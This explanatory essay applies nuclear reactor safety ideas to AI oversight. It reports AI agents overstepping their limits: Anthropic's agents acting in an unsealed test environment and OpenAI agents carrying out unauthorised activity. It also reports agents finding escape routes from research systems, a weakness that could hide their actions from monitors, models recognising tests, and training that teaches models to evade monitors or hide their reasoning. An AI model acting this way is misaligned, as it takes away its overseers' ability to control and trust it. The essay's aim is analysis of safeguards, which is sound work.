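OpenAI wants developers to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A shared curve of these scores would be the closest AI equivalent of a decay-heat formula. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from other techniques, such as having a model reason step by step. InfoCom reported that outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures either.

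A reactor crew's job gets easier each day after shutdown, but OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Even a perfect formula for predicting that difficulty would therefore show developers that their job is getting harder.

### How long do people have?

OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Control Room, the company's central stop system, then halts the model within 35 seconds, so the whole sequence takes about an hour. Anthropic's models were actively working for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each of the runs that led to its incidents, so a response within an hour could have cut most of them short.

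OpenAI's rule that doubt about an alarm should lead to a stop is a good one. Under FLEX, by contrast, a reactor crew that hesitates to declare an extended blackout delays the plan. Anthropic's experience supports the rule, because human reviewers there wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

But nobody can respond to a problem they haven't noticed. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one January incident, which came to light about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for closer reading. Reading them at one minute each would have taken a person about 77 working years, so Anthropic gave the job to Claude.

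Harms that build up slowly are hard to catch. The health-care program left people plenty of time to act, but no alarm alerted them to the harm. Damage to a reactor can also go unnoticed, as the corroded lid at Davis-Besse showed, but operators can open the reactor and look for corrosion because they know what sound steel looks like. An AI system that gradually makes many people's decisions slightly worse leaves no single event for an inspector to find.

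An AI agent can do some kinds of harm, such as deleting a file, in less time than a person takes to read an alert. Anthropic now uses a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and calls a person. People then do not need to respond as quickly, but this works only if the monitor recognises the action.

### Does the cause respond to the plan?

Many AI faults, such as a corrupted update, behave the same whether or not anyone is watching for them. The 2026 incidents also give some reassurance about agents. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, no agent tried to hide evidence or evade oversight, and each one worked alone. When OpenAI told its agents to look for ways out of its research systems, they found several, but the company says it found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

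Human attackers respond to defences, and training can produce something similar without any intention on the model's part. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward. If a developer penalises a model every time a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Anthropic changed the monitor it uses in training to avoid teaching models to evade it. It also tries not to train models on their own written reasoning, because that could teach them to hide their reasoning. However, it found that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident.

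A plan for catching AI misbehavior can change that behavior. METR and Redwood found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors. Their findings, as The Straits Times reported them, include no evidence that any agent had done this. Still, FLEX planners never have to consider whether a flood could look for a weakness in their defenses and exploit it.

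A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Pumps can't recognise a drill, so a successful FLEX drill is fair evidence that they work. In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn readers that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and to tell them to take account of evidence that the model can recognise tests and of the limits of its monitoring.

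Of the five conditions, this one fits AI least well. AI developers can't leave out deliberate attack, as FLEX can, but they can keep some checks secret and out of the model's reach.

### Is a stopped model safe?

A known safe end state is the easiest condition to meet, at least while the developer controls the model, because a stopped model needs no cooling, power or crew. Under Control Room, each research task needs permission before the model can produce anything, and if Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it is working again. A similar design probably cut off the last cooling at Fukushima's unit 1, but a blocked AI research task is only delayed.

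Stopping a product that people rely on is less safe. In the earlier example, it would affect the pharmacies within five days. Stopping a model also can't undo what it has already done. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Suppose 10,000 people download a model, the developer asks them to delete it, and 99% do. A hundred copies remain, and their owners can copy them again. The developer can't monitor these copies, limit what they can reach or shut them down. One of the works Hatz reviewed argues that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. Nuclear material can also spread, but people can't duplicate it for free.

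The best reply is that models run on computer chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. Controlling chips might slow the largest uses of a dangerous model, but it can't remove the copies on computers people already own. After release, society can only defend itself and recover. A developer can delay that point by first offering the model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access.

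Developers also have no agreed measure of when it is safe to start again. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model before Astra tried to attack forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But by the 3/N rule, even a hundred tests without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and the rule assumes that the model behaves the same outside the test.

### Ten safeguards and one shared cause

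Developers answer many of these doubts by using several safeguards at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all of them fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would.

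Real safeguards are somewhere in between. Suppose that one cause defeats every safeguard with probability c, and that without it each one fails independently with probability q. The chance that all n of them fail is:

P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

P can't fall below c, however many safeguards the developer adds. In the table, each safeguard fails one time in ten overall. In the last column, a tenth of those failures come from the shared cause, so c is 1 in 100 and q is 1 in 11.

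| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

A developer with three safeguards gains almost nothing by adding seven more, but halving the chance of the shared cause lowers the combined failure rate to about 1 in 170. For the same reason, TEPCO would have gained more by moving one switchboard upstairs than by buying more diesel generators for the basement. Kroll and colleagues make the related complaint that engineers often multiply small failure rates together and then ignore the result because it is tiny.

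Dung and Mai looked for shared causes among seven alignment techniques, which are ways of training or adjusting a model so that it behaves as intended. They compared the techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers can't or won't bear the technique's cost.
- Models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
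- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply their training in dangerous ways in new situations.

The next table counts how many of these conditions apply to each technique, according to their summary.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
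| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates them against written rules | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person judges | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Engineers adjust the model's internal activity | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
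| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, which then learn from the result | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are easy to combine with today's training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail because a model applies its training badly in new situations. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the easy techniques is risky, and that researchers should favour techniques with different weaknesses even if some of them fail more often. They are particularly interested in combining debate with representation engineering.

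Dung and Mai make a good case that adding more of the same kind of training gives less protection than it seems to. They don't estimate c, because they assigned no probabilities. A condition that could defeat two techniques need not defeat both at once. They call their classification exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For example, they list iterated amplification in their table as free of problems with deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

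More importantly for the comparison with FLEX, Dung and Mai left out monitoring and most other safeguards that work on a model from outside. They consider these safeguards promising because they work differently from alignment techniques. Limits on an agent's permissions hold even if its training went badly, roughly as an air-cooled generator can keep running when a water-cooled one loses its cooling water. But as with the generators and switchboards at Fukushima, both kinds of safeguard could still fail together if they depend on the same component.

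In Anthropic's incidents, one mistake may have weakened two safeguards, much as the loss of a shared switchboard can disable several safety systems. Anthropic's partner set up the test environment wrongly, leaving it unsealed although the models had been told it was sealed. Anthropic thinks the mistake may also have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real, weakening their restraint. The company admitted that it had largely been relying on a single layer of defence.

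Anthropic later tested some newer monitors on the records of the incidents. A monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the worst one because it accepted the model's arguments that nothing real was at stake. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour, so it is better to have monitors that look at different things than several that read the same explanation. The newer monitors had an advantage, though, because Anthropic already knew about the incidents it tested them on.

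### Safer design and safety cases

Some researchers think developers put too much effort into added protection. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that AI developers are repeating a mistake of the first reactor designers, who concentrated on producing energy and added safety devices later to control the weaknesses. They argue that Chernobyl showed why this is not enough. AI developers similarly train a model on a huge mixture of text first and then try to correct its behaviour. Aydin and colleagues want them to build values in from the start, for instance by rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single learner and ordering it from simple to complex.

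Nuclear history partly supports designing safety in from the start. France found its newest reactor much easier to harden than its older ones. AI developers can also redesign more easily than nuclear operators, because they train a new model every few months, while a nuclear plant runs for decades. But new reactors still have containments and backup pumps, because designers can be wrong about what is safe. Aydin and colleagues accept that early training in values might end up as one more layer of protection.

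Their proposal is also untested, and its most practical version is vulnerable to a common-cause failure because an existing model would rewrite the training text for the new one. If the existing model has a subtle, unnoticed fault, the new model could learn it from the beginning, and later corrections might miss it again.

Another approach is to make developers justify their design before they go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 during the company's second pause, proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier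 model. OpenAI described full safety cases as something to work towards, and expects them to be less rigorous than those for aircraft or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that nobody planned.

Control Room now requires an approved safety case for every task in which a model acts as an agent. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to run the model, much as British law puts it on nuclear operators. The requirement also makes OpenAI's pause more like a standing rule.

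A safety case can't replace general safeguards, though. It is an argument that serious harm is unlikely, and it can only cover harms that someone has thought of. FLEX is designed for situations where such an argument has failed. A good safety case for a training run would therefore include evidence that the developer can stop the run and limit the damage if the rest of the case is wrong.

The case's reliability also depends on the people who check it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to examine its safeguards during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the assessors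 are good choices, but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many of the published objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology concern weapons and treaties. Critics quoted by Hatz point out that a bomb has one purpose, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead its development, and governments don't agree about AI's dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. These are strong reasons to doubt that an agency like the IAEA could police AI. They are weaker objections to borrowing from reactor safety, since private companies also run many reactors and a national regulator doesn't have to search for a company that sells its product openly.

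The speed of AI development is a more serious difference. American operators had almost five years to put FLEX in place, and France will still be installing hardened equipment in the 2030s. OpenAI published its safety documentation for Astra less than four weeks after warning that the model might have reached its highest level of hacking ability. Hatz notes that AI is changing so fast that the most useful nuclear comparison might change before researchers finish studying the last one. This counts more against copying detailed nuclear rules than against preparing to stop and contain a system, because those preparations don't have to change every time the list of hazards does.

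AI also lacks an agreed safety goal, and this objection is harder to answer. According to some of the work Hatz reviews, the goals for AI may be ambiguous and the systems' inner workings are hard to inspect. Hatz replies that nuclear history still provides concepts for describing a problem precisely and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a fair defence of ideas such as common-cause failure and cliff edges, which are useful for AI whether or not anyone can define a safe model. But it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular model may run.

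Kroll and colleagues, by contrast, think that people exaggerate how new AI is and that safety science already applies to it. They argue that before disasters including Three Mile Island and Fukushima, people knew about the hazards and did not act. They also reject the focus on hypothetical future catastrophes from AI. On this view, preparing for unknown failures could distract companies from warnings they already have.

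The 2026 incidents partly support them. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same misbehaviour in earlier safety documents, and concluded that the incidents did not reveal a new kind of failure. But it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The company knew about the hazard but had underestimated it and not tested the combination that brought it out, which is close to what happened at Fukushima. A working barrier would have contained the agents despite these mistakes.
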